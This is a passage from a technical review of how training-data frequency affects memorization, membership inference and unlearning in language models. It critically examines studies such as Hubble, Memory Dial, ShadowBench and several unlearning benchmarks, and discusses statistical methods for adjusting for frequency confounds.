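*Hubble* also tests popularity directly. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books, judged by downloads from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They expected the models to memorize the popular books better because other pages would discuss them. The smaller model showed no noticeable difference, and the larger one showed only a slight advantage for popular books. This suggests that when the number of copies is equal, a book's fame has little effect on how well a model can recite it. Fame may matter more for facts about people, since thousands of pages can repeat a fact in different words,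 but few of the pages that discuss a novel quote the same paragraph.

Random assignment can leave small imbalances between groups by chance. To reduce this risk, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, first measured how predictable each book excerpt was to a model trained only on web text. They then formed 12 groups of 2,810 excerpts, balanced on that measure, and gave the groups between 1 and 128 exposures.

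### Turning up the pressure to memorize

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, vary the training procedure instead of the number of copies. They mix the ordinary loss with a sharpened one:

(1 − *α*) × ordinary loss + *α* × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss divides the model's raw scores for possible next tokens by 0.1 before converting them to probabilities, which exaggerates their differences. Raising *α* from 0 to 1 puts more pressure on the model to be confident about its training text. In all 30 combinations of model and test, higher values of *α* raised accuracy on questions included in training and left accuracy on other questions almost unchanged.

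To study frequency, the researchers sorted ordinary training text into three equal groups. They gave GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, 32 tokens of each sequence and measured its loss on the next 16. Lower loss means better recall.

| Group | Loss at *α* = 0 | Loss at *α* = 0.8 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High frequency | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 |
| Middle | 31.89 | 26.58 | 5.31 |
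| Rare | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 |

In the paper's table, the rare group improved most, both in absolute terms and as a percentage (19%, against 16% for the high-frequency group). This contradicts the introduction's claim that "frequent and repeated sequences benefit most". The results do support the weaker claim that rare text remained harder to recall. But loss did not fall steadily as frequency rose, because the middle group had a lower loss than the high-frequency group at both settings.

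Zhang and Emami's groups are also based on the average frequency of a sequence's tokens, not on how often the sequence was repeated, so a sentence made of common words counts as frequent even if it appears only once. Such a sentence is easier for a model to predict whether or not the model has seen it. The comparison would need unseen sequences from each group to show how much of the loss, or of its improvement, is due to memorization.

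### Redundancy as another factor

*Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks for properties of a text, apart from its frequency, that make a model more likely to memorize it. The researchers examined about 10,000 sequences from the training data of the Pythia models. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the output contained more than half of the two-token pairs in the real continuation. The study is observational because they didn't control the models' training data.

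The researchers report that frequency matters less for memorized text. In the largest model, as average token frequency rose across its range, the scores of memorized sequences fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.71, while those of the others fell from 0.15 to 0.05 and then rose to 0.40. But the researchers split the sequences by the same kind of score they then tried to explain. If repetition pushes a sequence's score above one half, the sequence moves into the memorized group, so comparisons within each group miss part of the effect of repetition. This could also explain an odd result in the other group, where scores dropped to zero for the most repeated sequences. The sequences left in that group would be the ones the model had failed to learn despite the repetition.

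The proposed extra factor is redundancy, or how much of a text could be removed without losing its meaning. The study finds that 79% of memorized sequences have low redundancy, which contradicts the conclusion in its abstract that "more redundant content becomes both more memorable and more fragile".

There may be a more basic problem. The paper's measure appears to be meant as

redundancy = 1 − *H* / log₂ *V*

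where *H* is the entropy of the tokens in the sequence (how varied they are, in bits) and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. This can't exceed 1, yet the paper reports average values of 4.15 to 4.45. A sequence of 32 tokens can have an entropy of up to 5 bits, so these values look like entropies. If they are, low values mean repetitive text, and the researchers may have labeled the two groups the wrong way round. Redundancy could well affect memorization, but this study doesn't establish in which direction.

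### Guessing what was in the training set

Membership inference uses a trained model to infer whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest method classifies texts with a low loss as training data. It has the same weakness as recollection, because a common greeting has a low loss even in a model that wasn't trained on the document containing it.

Calibration tries to correct for this by estimating how easy the text would be for a model that hadn't seen it. One approach subtracts the target model's loss from that of a reference model:

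score = reference loss − target loss

Suppose a greeting has a loss of 0.5 in both the target and reference models, while a private letter has a loss of 2.4 in the target and 3.0 in the reference. By raw loss, the greeting looks more memorized. Subtracting the target loss from the reference loss gives calibrated scores of 0 for the greeting and 0.6 for the letter, so the letter now looks more memorized. Counterfactual memorization uses the same subtraction, but with retrained models instead of a single reference model.

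The reference model must not have been trained on the letter, or the subtraction will remove some of the evidence of memorization. It also needs to have learned from similar text, because otherwise the difference may only reflect subject or style. Tiwari and colleagues note that baselines trained on different data are hard to make accurate. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) describes a workaround for people without the original data, which is to train the reference model on text that the target model generates. That text could contain memorized passages, which the reference model would then learn.

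A second approach divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib. Repetitive text compresses well, so the division partly offsets its naturally low loss. A third, Min-K%++, uses only the least expected tokens and adjusts each one's log-probability for how the model spread probability over the alternatives.

Wei and colleagues tested these scores on their largest model, using the texts with no copies as non-members. The table gives the AUROC for separating these non-members from texts with different numbers of copies.

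| Text and score | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular books, raw loss | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Unpopular books, zlib | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Unpopular books, Min-K%++ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Test questions, raw loss | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Test questions, zlib | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Test questions, Min-K%++ | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

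None of the methods does much better than guessing on texts with a single copy, and all of them are nearly perfect on texts with 64. The zlib correction never beats the raw loss, here or on the biographies. This is partly because the random design makes members and non-members equally predictable on average, which leaves no overall bias to remove. But individual texts still differ in predictability, and a good correction should reduce that noise, as Min-K%++ seems to do for texts with a few copies.

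Older tests lack this protection. The well-known WikiMIA test used Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cutoff as members and later ones as non-members. Other researchers found that clues to an article's date were enough to separate the two groups, so a method could score well on the test without detecting anything about training.

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) applies the same idea to tokenizers, which have no loss to compare. It tests whether a dataset was used to build a tokenizer by looking for tokens that are frequent in the dataset but rare elsewhere, and compares the result with tokenizers built without the dataset. Tokens that are common everywhere are poor evidence that the dataset was used, just as famous names are poor evidence of memorization.

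### From small models to large ones

Controlled training can show that repetition causes memorization and that two measures can give different results for the same model, but not how many copies of a text a commercial model needs to memorize it. In *Hubble*, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens were enough for the larger model to fill in a missing detail of a biography almost every time, if the attacker already knew most of the rest. At the same frequency, the 32 trillion tokens used to train one of DeepSeek's V4 models would contain about 5,000 copies. Larger models memorize from fewer copies, so the number needed is probably lower, but no experiment at this scale shows by how much.

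Training schedules also differ. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained for 60 epochs and Ghosh and colleagues for 50, whereas developers usually train on most of a large corpus only a few times. Each run of *Memory Dial* lasted 449 training steps. An effect that builds up over dozens of epochs may be much weaker in ordinary pretraining.

Inserting exact copies is also a simplification. When Wei and colleagues instead inserted differently worded versions of each biography, the models could still supply the personal details. With many insertions, the larger model supplied them from a name alone more accurately when trained on the reworded versions than on exact copies.

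## Unlearning tests on rare and frequent facts

If repetition strengthens a model's memory of a text, it may also make the text harder to remove. Developers may want to remove a private person's details, a copyrighted book or instructions for making a weapon. Retraining a large model without the unwanted text is too expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning methods, which adjust a finished model with a small amount of further training. They judge a method by how much the model retains of the facts it was supposed to lose, called the forget set, and how much it retains of its other knowledge and abilities.

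Most unlearning research treats all facts alike. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) point out in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* that it does not distinguish between removing the fact that Montreal is in Canada and removing somebody's phone number.

### The unlearning objective

Most methods minimize a sum of two losses:

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model becomes less likely to give the unwanted answers. The retain loss, weighted by *α*, is usually the ordinary training loss on a retain set, a sample of facts the model should keep. Without the retain loss, training often ruins the whole model.

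Krishnan and colleagues compared three forget losses. For a question *x* with the answer *y*, they are:

- Gradient ascent: log *P*(*y* given *x*)
- SimNPO: −(2/*β*) log *σ*(−(*β*/*L*) log *P*(*y* given *x*))
- Refusal training: −log *P*("I don't know" given *x*)

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Its loss has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the answer's probability long after the model has stopped giving that answer, which damages other knowledge. In SimNPO, *L* is the number of tokens in the answer, *β* is a constant and *σ* is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. As the answer becomes improbable, the SimNPO loss levels off near zero and the training updates shrink. Refusal training teaches the model a new response to the question and lowers the probability of the old one only as a side effect.

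### Biographies of invented people

In half of their study, Krishnan and colleagues controlled the training data completely by inventing 10,000 people and training small GPT-2 models from scratch on their biographies. Each person had a birthday, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of work. A sixth of the people got ten times as many biographies as the others, which repeated each person's facts in different words. The researchers also trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach the format, and kept the questions about the other half for testing.

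By the end of training, the models could complete nearly all the biographies and answer about 80% of the held-out questions, with little difference between the frequent group and the others. A knowledge test at that point would not have revealed which people the models had seen more often.

The researchers then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about either the frequent group or an equally large rare one. When they removed employers from the smallest model, with 20 million parameters, its score on the questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when they prompted it with a biography that stopped just before the employer's name, it retained about 20 points more of its original knowledge for the frequent group. An evaluator who only asked questions would have concluded that the method worked equally well on both.

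The pattern held for other facts, for models with up to 210 million parameters, and for SimNPO. Larger models also kept more of the biographies while losing the ability to answer questions about them.

Refusal training was the exception, as biography completion never fell below 98% for either group. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models memorized "I don't know", a phrase they had not seen before, as the response to these questions. If so, refusal training caused almost no loss of knowledge for frequency to affect.

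This is the best evidence that repetition itself makes a fact harder to remove. The facts were random, so the groups differed only in the number of biographies, and both started from about the same level of knowledge. But training lasted 100 epochs, so even the rare biographies appeared at least 100 times each. The experiment therefore compares well-learned facts with even better-learned ones, and its models are thousands of times smaller than current commercial models.

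### Capitals, authors and general facts

The other half of the study used real facts and OLMo-7B. Krishnan and colleagues collected questions about capital cities, book authors and general facts. They used infini-gram to count how often each question's subject and answer appear within 200 tokens of each other, then split each set of questions into three equal groups by count. They unlearned either the frequent or the rare group and used the middle one as the retain set.

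| | Median count, rare group | Median count, frequent group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| General facts | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Book authors | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

They tested the model with reworded versions of the questions. They also showed it a question with the right answer and measured the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False". They divided each score by its value before unlearning so that a low starting score on rare facts would not be mistaken for forgetting.

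For the same loss of general ability, the model forgot rare facts faster and more completely than frequent ones. Its answers about frequent facts either declined less or got worse while its true-or-false score stayed above 99% of the starting value. In the second case, the model could still recognize answers it could no longer produce.

The main text says that scores fell further on rare facts in both tests in every experiment. For books, though, the plot captions report this difference only for generated answers with gradient ascent, and only for the true-or-false test with refusal training. Books also have the smallest ratio between the two groups, so a weaker effect there would make sense.

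With refusal training, rare facts again fell faster than frequent ones on both tests for capitals and general facts. The result from the small models therefore doesn't show that frequency has no effect on refusal training. OLMo-7B's training data probably contained many refusals, so the model had less need to memorize a new phrase.

"Rare" and "frequent" are also relative labels. Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad, are in the rare group even though they appear together 44,341 times, twice the median for the frequent books. If the absolute count determined how hard a fact is to remove, some rare capitals should have been harder to remove than most frequent books, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

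### What else differs between frequent and rare facts

Real facts, unlike those about the invented people, differ in more than how often they appear. The frequent general facts include which continent Canada, Mozambique and Libya are in, and what brewing produces. The rare ones include which company published *Pac-Man Pinball Advance*. A model that had lost the specific fact about Libya could still infer the continent from other facts about the country, or guess from a handful of options. The questions about capitals avoid most of this problem because they all test the same kind of fact.

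Famous subjects are also connected to more of what the model should keep. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) found in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* that every method they tested on image classifiers did worse when the classifier's internal representations of the forget and retain images overlapped more. Text about China and Beijing presumably overlaps with much more of a model's knowledge than text about Aruba does, so a retain loss would resist its removal more.

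Zhao and colleagues also found that most methods had more trouble with images the classifier had memorized, which are mostly unusual ones. This seems to conflict with Krishnan and colleagues' result, but the two studies had different goals. Zhao and colleagues wanted a model that behaves as if it had never seen particular images, and one ordinary image makes little difference to a model trained on many like it. Krishnan and colleagues wanted to remove a fact, whichever documents it came from.

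The model's confidence in an answer may also matter. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) shows that when training pushes a model toward a single target token, the initial push on the model's raw scores has a strength of 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the token's current probability. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of the push but keeps its strength. An answer with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of 0.02, and one with a probability of 0.60 gets a push of 0.80, so gradient ascent would start 40 times more weakly on the fact the model is more confident about. Common optimizers reduce this difference by rescaling the pushes. The difference should mostly disappear in refusal training, because a refusal starts out improbable for both kinds of fact. Rare facts in OLMo also fell faster under refusal training, so the difference in push strength can't fully explain why they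 fall faster.

Errors in the counts probably make the effect look smaller than it is, because they can put famous facts in the rare group, which makes the two groups more alike. For example, the rare books include *Othello* because the question set lists it under its full title, *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, which few people write out.

### Asking about someone without the name

Most unlearning tests name the person the model is supposed to forget. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, November 2026), a benchmark, describes the person instead. A question might say that "the subject" founded the space company Blue Origin in 2000 and ask which of four statements is about the same person. The correct statement says that the subject founded Amazon. The model has to identify Jeff Bezos from the first fact and then connect him to the second. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

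The questions cover people in technology, tennis players and actors. Maharjan and Liu scored popularity within each field by combining percentile ranks for page views (50%), number of references (30%) and length of the Wikipedia article (20%). The popular tier is the top 10%, and the obscure tier is the bottom 10% of those with at least 15 sentences of text. The wrong options describe people of the same gender, tier and generation because models had ruled out options using clues such as "Best Actress" or a date.

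For comparison, they also put the person's name back into each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | GPT-5.4, named | GPT-5.4, unnamed | Claude Sonnet 4.6, named | Claude Sonnet 4.6, unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, popular | 97.6 | 92.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 |
| Technology, obscure | 89.1 | 76.6 | 91.6 | 80.7 |
| Tennis, popular | 93.4 | 87.3 | 93.4 | 88.1 |
| Tennis, obscure | 85.1 | 78.0 | 84.8 | 79.1 |
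| Actors, popular | 96.8 | 95.4 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Actors, obscure | 77.6 | 56.9 | 78.4 | 61.7 |

The models score lower on obscure people in both versions, by 7 to 21 points with the name and 9 to 38 points without it. Each row is based on more than 1,000 questions, so these differences aren't noise. They also persisted in a smaller test with equal numbers of people in each popularity tier.

Maharjan and Liu conclude that models depend fundamentally on names to retrieve facts. The figures for popular people hardly support that, since hiding the name cost the two models between 0.6 and 6.1 points. A simpler explanation is that the unnamed version requires two facts and the named version only one. If *a* is the score with the name, and the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, the share of answers it knows is

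*k* = (*a* − 0.25) / 0.75

If identifying the person from a description succeeds equally often, and independently, the expected score without the name is

0.25 + 0.75*k*²

For GPT-5.4 on obscure actors, *k* is 0.70, the expected score is 62%, and the actual score is 57%. The formula is never off by more than seven points across all 12 pairs of scores in the table. Most of the drop is therefore expected from chaining two imperfect steps, which fails more often for obscure people because each step is less reliable.

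### Unlearning Elon Musk

Maharjan and Liu then tried to remove knowledge of Elon Musk from two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 300 questions and answers that name him. They chose versions of each model that no longer produced his name when asked directly. They tested these versions only on questions that didn't name Musk and that the original model had solved by identifying him, so every score started at 100%. They also recorded how often the modified model mentioned Musk in its written reasoning. NPO, an earlier method related to SimNPO, measures the answer's probability relative to the original model's.

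| | Correct about Musk | Reasoning names Musk | Correct about similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 58.4% | 93.5% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, gradient ascent with retain loss | 68.8% | 89.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen, NPO with retain loss | 64.9% | 92.2% | 75.8% |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 38.9% | 0% | 48.4% |
| Llama, gradient ascent with retain loss | 40.0% | 2.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama, NPO with retain loss | 35.0% | 36.4% | 36.5% |

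Qwen still identified Musk from descriptions about 90% of the time. Llama mostly stopped identifying him, but it lost nearly as much knowledge of the people it was supposed to remember, so the training seems to have damaged the model in general.

The paper calls this an "illusion of forgetting", but Qwen only partly appeared to forget. Two of the three methods only slightly reduced the overlap between its answers to direct questions and the correct answers, from 0.31 to 0.27 and 0.28. NPO lowered this score to 0.11, but also lowered the score on unrelated questions from 0.23 to 0.13. That looks more like a change in how the model writes than a loss of facts about Musk.

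To see whether popularity matters, the researchers repeated the NPO experiment on Qwen with people from every field and tier. The row for popular technology figures shows the earlier Musk result.

| | Correct answers | Reasoning names the person |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, popular | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Technology, obscure | 90.0% | 0% |
| Tennis, popular | 79.0% | 74.0% |
| Tennis, obscure | 60.0% | 0% |
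| Actors, popular | 36.6% | 76.7% |
| Actors, obscure | 62.5% | 0% |

Maharjan and Liu observe two kinds of leak. The model reconstructs the forbidden name for popular people, while its output for obscure people never includes the name but still links the facts directly. They consider the second kind a worse privacy risk because a filter for the name would miss it.

The evidence for the second kind is limited. The paper doesn't give the number of questions behind each percentage, but the figures for obscure people match 9 correct out of 10, 3 out of 5 and 5 out of 8. Totals that small are plausible because the benchmark has only about 8 to 11 questions per obscure person on average, before the researchers drop those the original model got wrong. Random guessing would get at least 3 out of 5 right about 10% of the time.

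Qwen may also never have relied on information about who these people were. In the main benchmark, it scored 56.7% on obscure technology figures both with and without their names, and about 40% on obscure actors either way. If the name makes no difference, the model is probably matching statements by topic. For example, two facts about the same small software field seem to belong together, whoever they describe. An unlearning method aimed at the person would not remove that skill, so the model would still answer correctly even if it held no private information about anyone.

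For the popular actors, Qwen named the actor in 77% of its reasoning but got only 37% of the answers right, not far above guessing. The naming rate counts any mention of the name, even in a confused answer, so a high rate doesn't mean the other facts survived unlearning.

In a separate check, the researchers took 50 questions that Qwen had answered correctly and told it not to mention the subject's name in its reasoning. Its accuracy fell to 63%. This suggests that naming the subject helps, but a model would also miss some questions it had answered correctly if asked again without that instruction, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

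### Where the common benchmarks fall

Unlearning benchmarks use facts of very different frequency. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) describes three benchmarks, and Singh and colleagues introduced a fourth, LPF ("less prominent facts").

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Exposure in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 200 invented authors | None; researchers add the facts by fine-tuning |
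| WPU | 100 of the least-viewed people on Wikipedia | Very low |
| LPF | 100 details of five historical events, such as the Cod Wars | Low to moderate |
| RWKU | 200 famous people | Very high |

The order comes mostly from how researchers chose the subjects, because nobody seems to have counted how often the facts in all four tests appear in a single corpus. Singh and colleagues compared two of the tests by measuring the average log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B gives to each token of the correct answer. It was −1.78 for LPF and −0.52 for a sample of questions about four RWKU celebrities, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 17% and 59%. This is only an indirect measure of training frequency, because probability also depends on how predictable an answer is.

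Bushipaka and colleagues argue that RWKU is unrealistic because people who ask for removal usually have a moderate online presence. That may be true of privacy requests, but a publisher who wants a bestseller removed would care more about unlearning for famous entities. Their own experiments used WPU, whose people were obscure in pretraining, but they first fine-tuned the model for ten epochs on the facts it would later unlearn.

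### Comparing methods across benchmarks

Suppose method A removes 90% of rare facts and 40% of frequent ones, while method B removes 80% of rare facts and 60% of frequent ones. If one team tests A on little-known people and another tests B on celebrities, the published scores will be 90% and 60%. A will look much better, although B is better at removing facts about celebrities. Both scores are accurate, but the difference between them reflects the frequency of the facts as well as the methods.

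Singh and colleagues tested six methods on both LPF and RWKU. They asked each question in many wordings and counted the fact as still known if the model answered any of them correctly. DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the real answer. JensUn, their own method, trains it to reply "No idea" using a bounded loss.

| Questions still answered correctly | LPF | RWKU |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.0% | 78.6% |
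| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 2.0% | 22.1% |
| NPO | 6.0% | 50.4% |
| SimNPO | 32.0% | 42.7% |
| DPO | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| JensUn | 0.0% | 6.1% |

All six methods left more knowledge of the famous people than of the less famous ones, although the models had started from similar scores. NPO is far ahead of SimNPO on LPF but behind it on RWKU, so the choice between them depends on which benchmark is used.

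The difference in results can't all be attributed to frequency, because the two tests also used different models and training data. For LPF, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget rewordings of the test questions themselves. For RWKU, they trained Phi-3 Mini to forget using paragraphs about each person and then asked it questions, which is a harder task. The two scores for NPO differ by 44 points, and the design does not show how many of those points come from the fame of the subjects.

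Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, ran a shared set of methods on several benchmarks and found another reversal. On TOFU, RMU, which scrambles a model's activations when it reads the unwanted text, removed the least knowledge. The model still gave the true answers an average probability of 0.82, compared with 0.29 after NPO. On RWKU, RMU left less knowledge than NPO, SimNPO or DPO, though it also cut the model's general ability score from 63.5 to 46.5. Here too, the base models differed between the benchmarks.

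Changing a setting can reverse the ranking of two unlearning methods, even on a single benchmark. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, October 2026), a study of models that read both images and text, RMU clearly beat a method called KL Min at one learning rate but lost by a wide margin at a rate five times higher.

### Knowledge from fine-tuning and from pretraining

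TOFU also differs from RWKU in that its models learned the facts in a brief, recent round of fine-tuning. Chew and colleagues tested whether that makes a difference. They fine-tuned two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on invented people and landmarks. They then applied the same unlearning method, NPO, with the same settings to this new knowledge and to the models' existing knowledge of real faces and landmarks, and compared the two.

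The fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the forget set, while the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods removed very little and others severely damaged the model.

They also give a theoretical argument. Knowledge from fine-tuning can always be removed at no cost by going back to the parameters from before the fine-tuning. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier version to return to. Suppose the model's score on the unwanted fact has to fall by *γ*, and that moving the parameters by one unit changes this score by at most *K*. The parameters then have to move a distance of at least *γ*/*K*. If a move of distance *d* costs at least *μd*²/2 in other knowledge, apart from a possible gain of at most *εd*, the total cost is at least

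*μγ*²/(2*K*²) − *εγ*/*K*

This is positive when *ε* is small enough. The result depends heavily on assuming that every move carries a penalty that grows with the square of the distance, which is close to assuming from the start that the model's knowledge is entangled. Chew and colleagues call the assumption strong.

The experiment is more persuasive than the theorem, but it doesn't isolate frequency. The real landmarks appeared in far more training text and images than the fictitious ones, and the models also learned about them earlier and alongside everything else. The researchers also used small add-on sets of parameters for both fine-tuning and unlearning, which might make recent changes easier to undo. A high forgetting score on TOFU could therefore reflect few exposures, recent learning or both. The biographies that Krishnan and colleagues used avoid this ambiguity, because the models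 learned about the frequent and rare people in the same training run.

The *Hubble* models would allow a similar test at a larger scale. The number of copies of each biography was random, so a researcher could apply one method separately to people whose biographies appeared 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in training. Hu and colleagues have run seven methods on facts about people and other entities in these models, but they report a single forgetting score for each method and don't break it down by number of copies.

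## When and how to adjust for frequency

Breaking a forgetting score down by number of copies would show how much it depends on frequency. Whether a researcher should then adjust for frequency depends on what the test is for.

### Three roles for frequency

In a test of a truth probe, frequency affects both the model's activations and whether its answers are right. The researcher only wants to know whether the probe can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so they should adjust for frequency.

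Now suppose a researcher asks whether a model knows less about African towns than about European towns of the same size. If people have written less about the African towns, the model saw them less often and learned less. Frequency is then a step in the causal chain:

*location of the town* → **training frequency** → *what the model knows*

Comparing only towns with equal numbers of mentions tests whether location matters apart from frequency. The gap may disappear in that comparison, but people who ask about African towns will still get worse answers. Similarly, job applicants with rare names will still get worse results even if adjusting for name frequency removes the gap.

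The effect of frequency can also be what a developer wants to measure. A developer who wants to know how well a model handles obscure subjects should report its accuracy at each level of frequency, because adjusting for frequency would remove the differences they are looking for.

Epidemiologists call an adjustment over-adjustment when it makes an estimate less accurate. Adjusting for a step in the causal path usually shrinks the estimated effect, but it can exaggerate or reverse it, as Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null*. In their simulated data, women with more education had a breast cancer risk two percentage points higher than other women. Education lowered their risk by making them less likely to smoke, but raised it in other ways. Adjusting for smoking removed only the effect that lowered the risk, so the estimated difference rose to 13 points.

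The same thing could happen with the towns. Suppose low frequency lowers accuracy on the African towns by 20 points, but their questions are easier for some other reason, which raises it by 10. The model is 10 points worse on African towns, but after adjusting for frequency it would look 10 points better.

No statistical test can determine which role frequency plays. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* that a common cause and a causal step can produce identical correlations and are tested in the same way. The researcher has to decide based on the research question and knowledge of how models learn.

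Selecting test items can also distort a comparison. Unlearning researchers often keep only facts that the model answered correctly before unlearning. A model may answer correctly because a fact is frequent or because it is easy to learn or guess, so the obscure facts that pass this filter are probably easier than average. Comparing how well unlearning removes obscure and famous facts then also compares easy facts with harder ones. Whether the model answers correctly is a collider, meaning a variable with two causes, and selecting on a collider can create a link between its causes even if they were unrelated.

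### Stratifying and matching

Researchers who control the training text can shuffle it or assign numbers of copies at random. Everyone else has to adjust afterwards.

Stratifying assumes that items in each band have nearly the same frequency. Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024) warn in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* that sorting a continuous quantity into a few broad categories adds measurement error, even if the original figures were exact.

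The researcher also has to decide how to combine the bands. *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data*, a paper on medical risk scores, defines an age-adjusted score by comparing only pairs of people of the same age. Similarly, a truth probe can be scored by comparing right and wrong answers about equally frequent entities. If the researcher pools all these pairs, a band with twice as many of each kind of answer supplies four times as many pairs, so the largest bands dominate the result. A probe that works only on famous people could then look good or bad depending on how many famous people are in the test, so it is safer to report each band separately.

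Matching means choosing right and wrong answers with the same spread of entity frequencies. In the earlier example, a model answered 400 of 500 questions about popular entities correctly and 100 of 500 about obscure ones. A researcher could keep 100 right and 100 wrong answers from each group. A detector that responds only to popularity would then score 0.50, but the researcher would have discarded 600 of the 1,000 answers. The remaining 400 may be unusual, because they include every wrong answer about a popular entity and every correct answer about an obscure one.

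Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) recommend a similar method for brain scans in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*. They balance only the test set and train on the remaining data. A probe trained this way may still learn popularity, but that does not raise its test score. They also note that the method is failing if repeated attempts to draw a balanced test set keep selecting the same items, which happens when the confound and the target are too closely related.

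Researchers can match items on popularity without discarding data by designing the questions to do so, for example by using each city in both a true and a false statement. Abdallah and colleagues took this approach by changing only the wrong options, which isolates the effect of popularity only if the popular options are no more plausible than the others. They found a correlation below 0.24 between popularity and plausibility. Even a weak correlation can matter when researchers select extreme cases, such as the three most popular of 20 candidates.

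### Regression and partial correlation

Regression uses all the items and estimates how two variables would be related if frequency were held constant. It assumes the researcher has modeled the effect of frequency correctly. A straight line fitted to raw counts mostly reflects a few very frequent entities, such as China. Using the logarithm of the counts helps, and fitting a flexible curve is safer still.

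Yu and colleagues list several other mistakes. One is dropping a plausible confound because its effect isn't statistically significant, since it can still bias the result. Another is subtracting the confound's estimated effect from the outcome and then analyzing what is left, which generally doesn't give the same answer as including the confound in the regression. Controlling for many other variables also doesn't make up for omitting the right one, as van Loon and colleagues found when they added name frequency to their study of tweets.

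Partial correlation is simpler but makes strong assumptions about the shape of the data. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) shows that even rank-based partial correlation can give false positives when relationships are slightly curved. This is a concern for probe scores, which often bunch near 0 and 1.

Some researchers instead try to remove frequency from the activations before they train a probe. Chyzhyk and colleagues explain that they should estimate its effect on the training items alone, because including the test items would leak information between the two sets. A very flexible removal method can also delete some of the signal the researcher is looking for.

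### Baselines and tests beyond frequency

A frequency-only baseline predicts the right answers from counts or page views alone. If it scores as well as the probe, the probe's score isn't evidence that the probe detects truth. Chyzhyk and colleagues describe the same comparison in autism research, where scientists checked whether brain scans predicted the diagnosis better than patients' movement in the scanner did. A tie doesn't show that the probe is useless, because the probe may get the same score from different information.

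It is tempting to check for confounding by correlating the probe's scores with frequency, but this doesn't work. In the example with 1,000 entities, even a perfect truth detector would have a correlation of 0.6 with popularity, because most of the right answers concern popular entities. Spisak separates two better questions:

- Among entities of equal frequency, do the scores still distinguish right answers from wrong ones? If not, frequency could explain everything the probe achieves.
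- Among answers that are equally correct, do the scores still follow frequency? If so, frequency affects the probe, even if the probe also detects truth.

Spisak's test for the second question shuffles frequencies among the items while preserving the relationship between frequency and correctness. If the real frequencies match the probe's scores much better than the shuffled ones do, the probe is confounded. The test needs only the finished probe's scores, so it requires no retraining.

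### Other things that vary with frequency

Even a perfect adjustment for frequency could miss the real cause, because rare and frequent entities differ in other ways.

Adjusting for token count makes sense if a probe might be detecting long names. But tokenizers split names into more pieces partly because they are rare, so token count is a step on the causal path from frequency to the measurement. Adjusting for it in a study of frequency's total effect is therefore over-adjustment.

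Language is another possible confound. Brzezinka kept the Polish names in a set of questions and translated the rest of each question into English. Probes trained in one language kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC in the other. When the entities were also new to the probes, the probes kept 98% to 100% in the Bielik models but only 74% to 93% in Gemma-4. The language of the question therefore explains little of the result for Bielik. Because the names stayed Polish, the experiment can't rule out an effect of the names' language.

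Page views may reflect fame that an entity gained after the training data ended, so they can overstate how often it appeared in that data. Some kinds of fact are also easier to guess than others. If the obscure entities in a test are mostly villages and the famous ones mostly people, a difference in results may come from the kind of question as well as from popularity.

Difficulty is harder to separate from frequency. Abdallah and colleagues asked five models questions without any options, then gave each model multiple-choice versions of the questions it had answered correctly. When all the wrong options were more famous than the right answer, the models chose correctly only 52% of the time. Their earlier correct answers make ignorance a less likely explanation, but showing that fame caused the errors would require comparing the same questions with less famous wrong options.

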